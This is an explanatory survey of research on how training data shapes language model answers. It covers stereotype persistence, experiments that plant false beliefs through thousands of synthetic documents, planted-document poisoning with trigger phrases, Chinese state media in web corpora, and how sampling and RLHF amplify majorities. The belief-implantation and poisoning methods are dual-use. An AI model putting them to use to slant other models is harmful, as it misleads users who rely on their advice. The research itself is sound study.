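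Changing the data had less consistent effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data recipes (the sources, filters and proportions used). Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores up on one test and down on the other. Training on a mixture of two corpora did not always give a score between those from training on each alone. On the StereoSet test, a model trained only on the Dolma 1.7 corpus scored 60.97% and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.92%. Models trained on mixtures with a quarter or a half of DCLM-Baseline scored between the two, but the model trained on the mixture with three quarters scored 63.49%.

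That last result need not contradict the mixture equation, even though the equation always gives a value between those of its parts. The score counts the pairs in which the stereotyped option is more likely and ignores how much more likely it is, so it doesn't have to follow the equation. The gap may also be due to chance. When only the random seed changed, a smaller model's StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, and its CrowS-Pairs score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, though that category has only 72 pairs. The recipes still suggest that removing one suspicious source is a clumsy way to remove a particular bias, since the same associations occur elsewhere in the corpus.

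Post-training mostly left these associations in place. In the three model families compared, the preference for occupational stereotypes grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the word that triggers a stereotype, then copied internal activity between a pretrained model and its post-trained version, in either direction. This restored about as much of the original preference as copying in the model's own activity did, so the two versions seem to represent the stereotype similarly.

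None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and most of the analysis used models of around one billion, which are tiny by current standards. The results for stereotypes may also not hold for commercial claims. A stereotype appears in many kinds of writing, whereas a claim about one backup product might appear on a few dozen pages, so a model would probably learn it later. Post-training could have more effect on product advice if developers train for it specifically.

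### Learning to discount a source

The description so far has assumed that the model treats every passage as equally reliable. Training to reduce the loss could lead it to distinguish between sources. If statements from one source regularly help to predict other text and statements from another don't, a model that treats the two sources differently can make better predictions.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) looked for this effect in Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Short definitions in the training text linked each alias to a person, and each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of characters. Other training text contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag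 always agreed with these answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". The model saw about 1,000 aliases with each tag.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions or answers. When they asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those that had appeared with the reliable tag. Since all the new definitions were accurate, the difference must have come from its earlier training with the tags. The effect was small but statistically significant. It was stronger in larger models and disappeared when the tags had not originally predicted accuracy.

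Two details make the result less encouraging. The model had also partly absorbed the false definitions, although ignoring them would have helped it with the training questions. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, although the reliable tag beat the new one when they trained on all the data together.

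Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give more reason for doubt in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests for it included indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Except for some of the most absurd claims, the trained models generally acted on the false claims and defended them when another model argued against them.

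The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The model understood the warnings, since it cited them and identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

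The apparent prestige of the source made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to quote well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or nobody in particular, and the model absorbed the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. This suggests that stating a claim clearly and repeatedly in a vendor's whitepaper matters more than whose name is on the paper.

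### Why the two experiments disagree

The designs differ in how the model could learn what a label meant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 examples in which one tag marked statements that helped to predict the answers, and as many in which a different tag marked statements that didn't. Slocum and colleagues stated the meaning in words and gave the model no practice in acting on it. Disregarding the documents with warnings also wouldn't have made anything in their training data easier to predict, and the model still had to predict the false claims that followed the warnings.

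The two studies also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared two tags, and a model can absorb one kind of text more readily than another while still absorbing both. Slocum and colleagues checked whether the belief survived the warning at all. Both results could therefore hold for the same model.

In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the lessons about reliability and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the test asked who an alias stood for, but not when it asked for facts such as the country where the person had lived. The plain-language labels therefore affected only some of what should have followed from them. Only an instruction to pretend fully protected the model of Slocum and colleagues. They trained it on conversations that began by stating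 that the facts were false and telling the model to play along, and it did not carry the claims over into normal conversation.

Later work suggests that the number of examples affects whether a model learns how to treat marked text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a tag that contained the false fact. They wanted the model to accept any new fact they put in the tag. The original model acted on such facts in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to read the tag as a sign that what followed was false. The study did not test source labels, and the facts were in the prompt when the model answered. Still, it shows that a model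 can learn a general rule for treating marked text from many examples, which the documents with warnings did not provide.

All these experiments used invented material, unlike those that add real state news to a model's training. They also differ from cases where the model is given the documents when it answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that in those cases models do favor institutional sources such as governments and newspapers, but that simply repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse this preference.

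### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues also varied the amount of text. Training on 500 documents had little effect on whether the model adopted the false claims. It typically began to adopt them between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Plausible claims needed fewer documents than absurd ones. The probability the model assigned to a claim beforehand explained around 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

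With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as a wide range of documents for direct questions, but the wide range worked much better when the model had to apply the claim to something else. A vendor whose claim appears in press releases, comparison guides, tutorials and partner blogs produces this kind of variety, and removing near-copies leaves most of it in place.

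We can't infer from these numbers how many pages a vendor would need. The researchers trained a finished model on a narrow set of documents, half of which made the same claim, whereas a few thousand pages would be a minute part of the pretraining data. Krestnikov cites a 2025 finding that a small, nearly fixed number of planted documents can change a model's behavior. Such attacks typically attach the behavior to a rare trigger phrase. Hardly anything else in the corpus contains the phrase, so the planted documents supply nearly all the evidence about what should follow it. Shifting a belief about which backup product is most reliable is different, because the planted documents would have to compete with everything else written on the subject, in contexts that occur all the time.

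The distinction is less reassuring for obscure products. If the vendor and its partners wrote fourteen of the fifteen pages that mention a product, they too supply nearly all the evidence a model has for answering questions about it, even if no one planted anything.

The same shortage of other sources makes it hard for a model to learn to discount marketing. Marketing's recognisable style could in principle work like the unreliable tag, but the tag worked because the text contradicted it about 1,000 times. A test report behind a paywall can't provide such contradictions if the model isn't trained on it. Even many honest independent reports might never show the vendor's claim of a forty-minute restore to be false, because that restore really happened.

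## State media in training data: a case followed from source to answer

Governments can leave clearer traces in training data than vendors do. When a state sends newspapers a script, many of them print the same wording at once, and researchers who know the wording can search for it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such repeated wording to trace Chinese state media from newspapers into a web corpus, then looked for its effects in the answers of GPT and Claude models. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, was published in Nature in May and reports six studies. They accept that each study has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on how well the six fit together.

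### State wording on ordinary web pages

The researchers started with 530,694 articles that some of them had identified in earlier work as printed by Chinese newspapers at the direction of the central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries officially approved news. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. Their software compared documents by their runs of five consecutive words. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the score (cosine similarity) is

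s / √(m × n)

where s is the number of runs the documents share, and m and n are the numbers of runs in each. A score of 0.2 counted as a match. Two 400-word pages have 396 runs each, so they would match if they shared a passage of 84 words, which contains 80 runs (80/396 ≈ 0.20). Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other put it at 94.8%.

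More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. For documents about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This exaggerates the gap, because they found the state's text by its wording but counted Wikipedia's pages by their web address. Removing duplicates may also have deleted Wikipedia pages that other sites had copied. When they also searched for Wikipedia's text by its wording, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer comparison, the state's text is about 12 times as common.

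Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The list of known sites is incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. But a developer who blocked every site on the list would still keep most of the matching pages.

Most of these pages shared only some passages with the state's articles, and many combined unrelated content. Official phrases also spread through the Chinese internet without any directive, so the 1.64% includes pages written without state involvement. But the two collections cover only a small part of what the state publishes. Match rates were higher when the researchers used seven million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main television news.

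*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325 of them, according to a summary by Lantern. This shows that crawlers reach almost all official sites, but not how much text they collect from each.

### Phrases the models could finish

An open corpus can't show what OpenAI and Anthropic used for training. But models sometimes reproduce text that appears often in their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five GPT and Claude models would do this with phrases from state media. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it continued with something close to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases,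 which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases. A stricter definition of "close" roughly halved the rate.

Official Chinese is full of set formulas, and a model might complete one without having seen the article it came from. The researchers checked this by counting how many different endings the opening of each phrase had in a sample of CulturaX. About 44% of the openings of ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with about 6% for the state's phrases. The state's phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often as the ordinary ones.

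The researchers also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages. Four of the five could continue a report of Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a fire on a passenger plane in Moscow. Such cases are rare, but they are strong evidence that the models trained on some of this text. They don't show how much of it there was, or whether it affected the models' political answers. A model could also have learned a passage from a critical article that quoted it.

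### Adding scripted news to a model

To test the effect on answers, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on three sets of documents, producing a separate model from each:

- scripted news;
- unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
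- random Chinese web pages of similar length, without detectable state-coordinated wording.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same brief post-training, mostly in English. They asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama model without the extra pretraining. A rate of 50% would mean no overall change.

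After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China "a democratic country". The model trained on unscripted news denied that China was an autocracy and described its system as a hybrid, while the one trained on web pages still called it autocratic.

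The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between scripted and unscripted articles suggests that the script itself had an effect. But the researchers matched the articles only on broad topics such as local politics, so differences in subject matter could explain part of the gap.

Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them contain no more than 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as Slocum and colleagues needed for their invented claims.

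One of Nature's referees objected that the experiment trained a small model almost entirely on propaganda, whereas companies mix state media with neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that they had included two comparison sets and had post-trained the model afterwards, so its training did not end with propaganda. They agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training. They also warn that text used late in training probably has more influence than text used early, which would exaggerate the effect.

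The result held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training in the user's language may remove some of the slant.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models have been trained on Chinese state media, they should therefore be more favorable to China's government when the user writes in Chinese.

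The researchers first tested this on GPT-3.5, with a design they had registered in advance. They asked 70 questions about China in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favorable. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

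When a language model judged answers to a slightly different set of questions, the Chinese answer was more favorable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference did not shrink with model size, at least in these two pairs. Correcting the judge's verdicts with a sample of human judgments barely changed the results.

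An 88% result could come from small differences in tone that all point the same way. Since the mix of text in the training data is also unknown, we can't tell whether the models reduced, preserved or amplified the state's slant.

The language gap may have other causes. People writing in Chinese might describe China more warmly even if no government told them to. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because even web pages with no detectable state wording made the answers more favorable. But censorship also affects those pages, by removing criticism before a crawler can collect it. Comparing languages can't separate the effects of scripts, censorship and sincere patriotism.

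The researchers' own questions, such as whether a given leader was a dictator, might have been unusual, so they repeated the comparison with questions from real users. They took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favorable in Chinese.

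The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the same pattern should appear elsewhere. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that an answer in Turkmen, for example, draws mainly on text from Turkmenistan. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press was, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in the national language was more favorable than the one in English. In countries with the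 freest press, the two answers differed little or the English one tended to be more favorable, perhaps because a free press prints more criticism.

Countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, how much their people publish online, and other ways, so a correlation across 37 countries can't rule out every alternative explanation. The researchers did rule out a simple one, that models are more polite about everyone in certain languages. When they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. The results changed little when they used Spanish instead of English for comparison, or other measures of media freedom.

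The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians. Post-training can apparently hide a slant on some questions but not others.

### Novelty and newer models

The referee who criticised the Llama experiment also thought the main finding was unsurprising. Models are known to reproduce slants in their data, and earlier studies had found that political answers vary with the language of the question. The researchers replied that the slant could easily have disappeared, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language and post-training in one language carries over to others. They see their contribution as measuring how much influence remains. After the revision, the referee asked only for a clearer account of what was new.

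The paper's models were practically retired by the time it appeared. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report repeating their work with the latest GPT and Claude models, adding DeepSeek and Grok, and finding that the results "hold steady". GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. The article says they repeated all the analyses, but the paper lists only the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese with English and the cross-country study. The evidence that adding state media to training data changes a model's answers still comes from two small Llama models.

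### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when three conditions hold:

- it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text;
- it phrases its main ideas consistently, which makes them easy for a model to learn;
- it writes in a language that has relatively little training text and that few people use outside the country.

They looked for the effect of language in a different kind of official text, childhood vaccine schedules. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each dose. The most common answer from every model was the age recommended in the United States, partly because 43.1% of the countries officially follow the American schedule. Where a country's recommendation differed, the models still gave the American age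 between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time.

For the 487 recommendations that differed from the American ones, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4o gave the age that the country itself recommends. It did so about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% of the time for one with 98%. This fits their theory, although the questions didn't name a country, so a question in a widely shared language may have several correct answers. American text had a larger effect, usually outweighing the health ministry's recommendation even when a country had almost all of its language's speakers.

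### From governments to vendors

A vendor can meet the conditions of volume and consistent phrasing. In the backup example, deduplication left fourteen pages about a single test, and marketing departments deliberately repeat the same message. The state's wording on the websites of biotech firms and machine manufacturers also resembles a press release on resellers' websites, because in both cases the publisher's name no longer shows who wrote the text.

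Most vendors don't meet the language condition. Those that sell internationally publish in English, which has more training text than any other language, and customers, journalists and competitors also write about their products in English. The Chinese state can remove criticism as well as publish praise, but a backup company can't delete every complaint about lost invoices, and its competitors pay people to contradict it. A single vendor should therefore have less influence over answers about well-known products than a state has over answers about its own politics.

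This comparison is an inference, because all of Waight and colleagues' evidence concerns governments and public health authorities, although they argue that their reasoning also applies to companies. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the Llama experiment with vendors' whitepapers, independent tests of the same products and random pages on the same subject, then asking each model which product to buy.

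Some commercial questions are closer to the Chinese case, such as those about obscure products or in languages with few speakers. A local reseller may have written nearly everything in Estonian about a backup product. Vendors also agree on some points. They dispute which backup product is best, but few have any reason to publish a page explaining that a five-person firm could manage with two external disks and a calendar reminder.

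## How a majority in the data becomes near-unanimity in the answers

Suppose 70% of the comparisons in a corpus favor backup product A and 30% favor B. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data gives A a probability of 0.7, but the assistant built on that model may recommend A to almost everyone who asks. A's lead can grow during sampling, when software turns the model's probabilities into a single answer, and during post-training, which changes the probabilities themselves.

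### Sampling

Software writes an answer by drawing one token at a time at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much better. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(A) = p(A)^(1/T) / [p(A)^(1/T) + p(B)^(1/T)]

At T = 1, the split stays at 70/30. At T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84/16 after rescaling. If the software always picks the most likely token, which is the limit as T approaches zero, the split is 100/0. If A and B are equally good, the corpus has a skew of 20 percentage points. This skew grows to 34 points at T = 0.5 and to 50 points when the software always picks the most likely token.

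These figures assume that the recommendation depends on a single token, such as the first piece of the brand name. In a longer answer, an earlier sentence about ease of use may already have made one brand more likely. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one at random. If the software keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined 90%, a 92/8 split becomes 100/0 even at T = 1.

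Picking the most likely answer can be the right choice. If A's 70% came from honest tests, an adviser who recommended B to three buyers in ten to match the proportions would give those three worse advice. Picking the most likely answer is a problem when A has its majority because its vendor published more, since a moderate difference in marketing budgets can then determine nearly every recommendation.

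### Training on people's choices

In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their choices and expresses them as a number, the reward. An algorithm then trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because chasing the reward alone tends to exploit its flaws. The best possible solution gives an answer y to a question x the probability

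π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The usual assumption is that the odds of raters choosing A over B are exp(r_A − r_B). With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds, which can enlarge, keep or reduce a skew. If the model starts at 70/30 and 70% of raters also prefer A, the odds become 0.49 to 0.09, or 84/16 again. If the raters are evenly divided, the split stays at 70/30. If 60% of them prefer B, it falls to about 61/39.

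A weak penalty turns a small difference in raters' preferences into a large difference in the model's answers. Suppose the model starts at 50/50 and 51% of raters prefer A. The result is 51/49 with a penalty weight of β = 1, 60/40 with β = 0.1, and 98/2 with β = 0.01. With no penalty, the model maximises its reward by answering A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point with the same 51/49 example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one answer to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

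Xiao and colleagues were more worried about the penalty. It carries the starting model's bias into the result even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model gives B almost no probability, so the raters' preference for B hardly matters, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such cases in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small and outdated models. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model divided it much more evenly. This imbalance may have little to do with opinions. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A model that leans towards A could easily give a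 two-sentence recommendation of B a higher probability than a two-page recommendation of A.

### Raters who like familiar text

Raters may also add a lean of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favor text that reads as familiar. They call this typicality bias, and represent it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln π₀(y|x)

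Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The starting model's own probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Since exp((α/β) × ln π₀) is the same as π₀ to the power α/β, putting this reward into the formula for the best solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If A and B are equally useful, the last factor cancels out and leaves the starting distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that training has built it into the model. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. If the software then samples at T = 0.5, the exponent doubles to 4 and the split becomes 97/3.

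*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same question and the same rating for correctness, and finds that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities, with a standard error of about 0.07 for both. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated the more helpful one rose by 42% to 47%.

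Even among equally correct answers, the more predictable one may be better organised, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. The researchers also estimated α from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. The data therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

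Someone rating two recommendations of backup software usually reads two fluent paragraphs without seeing whether either product can restore a server. This is close to the case in which r_true cancels out, so the raters' taste benefits the product that the starting model already favored.

### How much variety finished models lose

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A and 30% of B. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose only B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70/30.

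The error on each task is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Always choosing A in the 70/30 task, for example, gives an error of 0.30. In all three model families tested, the average error across five such tasks was larger after post-training than in the base model. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training. Applying only part of the first stage's change to the model's parameters gave a smaller error, and exaggerating the change gave a larger one, so the training itself seems to be the cause.

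The one exception was on the 70/30 task, where the post-trained Llama 3.1 was almost perfect, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for its base model. The prompt gave the split in these tasks, so they test whether a model can spread out its answers when told to, not whether it exaggerates a majority in its training data.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people of various backgrounds, and compared the combined answers with those of real Americans. The average distance between the two was 0.46. When the model instead estimated the population's answers in one reply, the distance fell to 0.22. The model had learned more about minority opinions than its individual answers showed. An assistant that recommends A to everyone might therefore still describe the disagreement fairly well if a buyer asked about it.

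Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, which has several post-trained versions built from the same base model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning here mostly rewards answers that software can check.

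| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Think trained on examples from just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, yet recovered part of the lost variety when it trained on examples from more sources. Reinforcement learning alone removed little variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the method. Some of the lost variety had come from wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

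Even a small set of examples can affect a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

Estimates of how similar models' answers are depend heavily on what those answers are compared with. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked models open-ended questions 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored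 above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither study asked people the same questions, and people may also give similar answers when asked for, say, a metaphor for time.

### From sameness to amplification

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) uses the term "generative monoculture" for output that is much less varied than the source data. One way to measure this is the chance that two independent answers are identical. If the data favors A over B by 70 to 30, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For an assistant that always recommends A it is 1, or 1.72 times as high. An assistant that always recommends B, the minority choice, also scores 1, so a loss of variety doesn't show that the answers follow the majority in the data.

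Measures of amplification show whether a model's answers moved toward the majority in the data or away from it. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced a widely used one in 2017 for software that labels photos. For each activity, such as cooking, they calculated how much the share of the gender more common in the training photos grew in the software's predictions, then averaged the results over all activities. By this method, an assistant that turns 70/30 into 84/16 has an amplification of 14 points.

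In 2021, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky separated two errors that this score had combined. Software may guess a person's activity from their gender, or their gender from the activity. In backup advice, the first error would be assuming that a small firm needs product A, and the second would be assuming that anyone who asks about A works for a small firm.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, applied the idea to opinions, with data whose mix they controlled. They chose survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups differed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 training sets in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and used them to post-train three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their agreement score is

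Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where p is the first group's share of the training set, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's answer. When p is above 0.5, the amplification is Agr(p) − p. A model that trained on a 70/30 mix and gave the majority group's answer 85% of the time would score 0.15.

The researchers compared five sequences of training methods, and all five amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions covered in training. The models' probabilities were also more lopsided than the data, so picking the likeliest answer doesn't fully explain the effect. Adding general training material did not remove it. On questions outside the training, the answers moved in the same direction but by less, and levelled off once one side had more than about 70%.

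Amplification was weakest when the last training stage was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, although their answers still followed the mix of opinions in the data.

This experiment is the closest to the 70/30 example because the researchers knew the split in advance. But they added the opinions during post-training, while most vendor text enters during pretraining.

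### Amplifier or mirror

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* claims that models amplify bias rather than just mirror it, based partly on comparisons with human participants, whose answers aren't training data. A model could show a stronger bias than a laboratory sample and still match the bias in the internet text it was trained on.

Even a comparison with training data can make a model seem to amplify bias more than it does. In 2023, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written prompts. It seemed to exaggerate the training data's association of occupations with men or women. But captions in the training data often state the person's gender, while the prompts in the study named only the occupation. When the researchers compared the images with training examples whose captions resembled the prompts, much of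 the apparent amplification disappeared.

The same thing can happen with text. In the earlier example, wording the question like marketing copy raised the claim's probability from 55% to 76%. An auditor who compared the answers with the whole corpus would find 21 points of amplification, although the model had only matched the passages that sounded like the question. The buyer still gets the more slanted answer, but post-training didn't cause the increase.

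Training on examples doesn't have to narrow the answers either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on real people's survey responses. Before this training, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers, for three of the four models. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and became less varied. The paper also proves that the chance of two answers matching can't differ between the model and people by more than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answer distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1.

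This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning amplified the majority. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues had at most 200 questions per topic and reworded them to get more examples, while Skobelev and colleagues show that too little data can make answers either too varied or not varied enough. They also measured only how often answers match, which wouldn't reveal a model that favored the wrong side.

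Post-training can also remove a political lean. Liu and colleagues took models that strongly favored one party's opinions and trained them further on a balanced set. After supervised fine-tuning, the models agreed with both parties about equally, but after DPO they leaned almost as much as before. Other biases have been harder to remove. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left stereotypes largely unchanged, and according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, it reduces openly stated biases more than hidden ones. For example, models that describe African Americans favorably when asked directly have still assigned lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English.

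Reinforcement learning can also make a minority format dominant. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on mathematics problems with solutions in several formats, then rewarded correct answers. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. After reinforcement learning, it almost exclusively used the second format, which had been more accurate. The more accurate format usually became dominant, but when the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, that format became dominant instead, and accuracy fell.

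### When to expect each outcome

A model is likely to keep the 70/30 split if its post-training examples are plentiful and reproduce that split, and if the software samples at a temperature near 1. Few assistants that give product advice will meet these conditions, because their developers want one good answer rather than a representative sample of answers.

Reducing the skew requires information that the majority in the corpus doesn't provide. A reward based on the results of restore tests could supply it, much as correct answers did in mathematics. Fair raters alone would not reduce the skew, because if A and B are equally good and the raters are divided 50/50, the formula leaves the starting model's 70/30 split unchanged. With β = 1, 70% of the raters would have to prefer B for the model to recommend A and B equally often.

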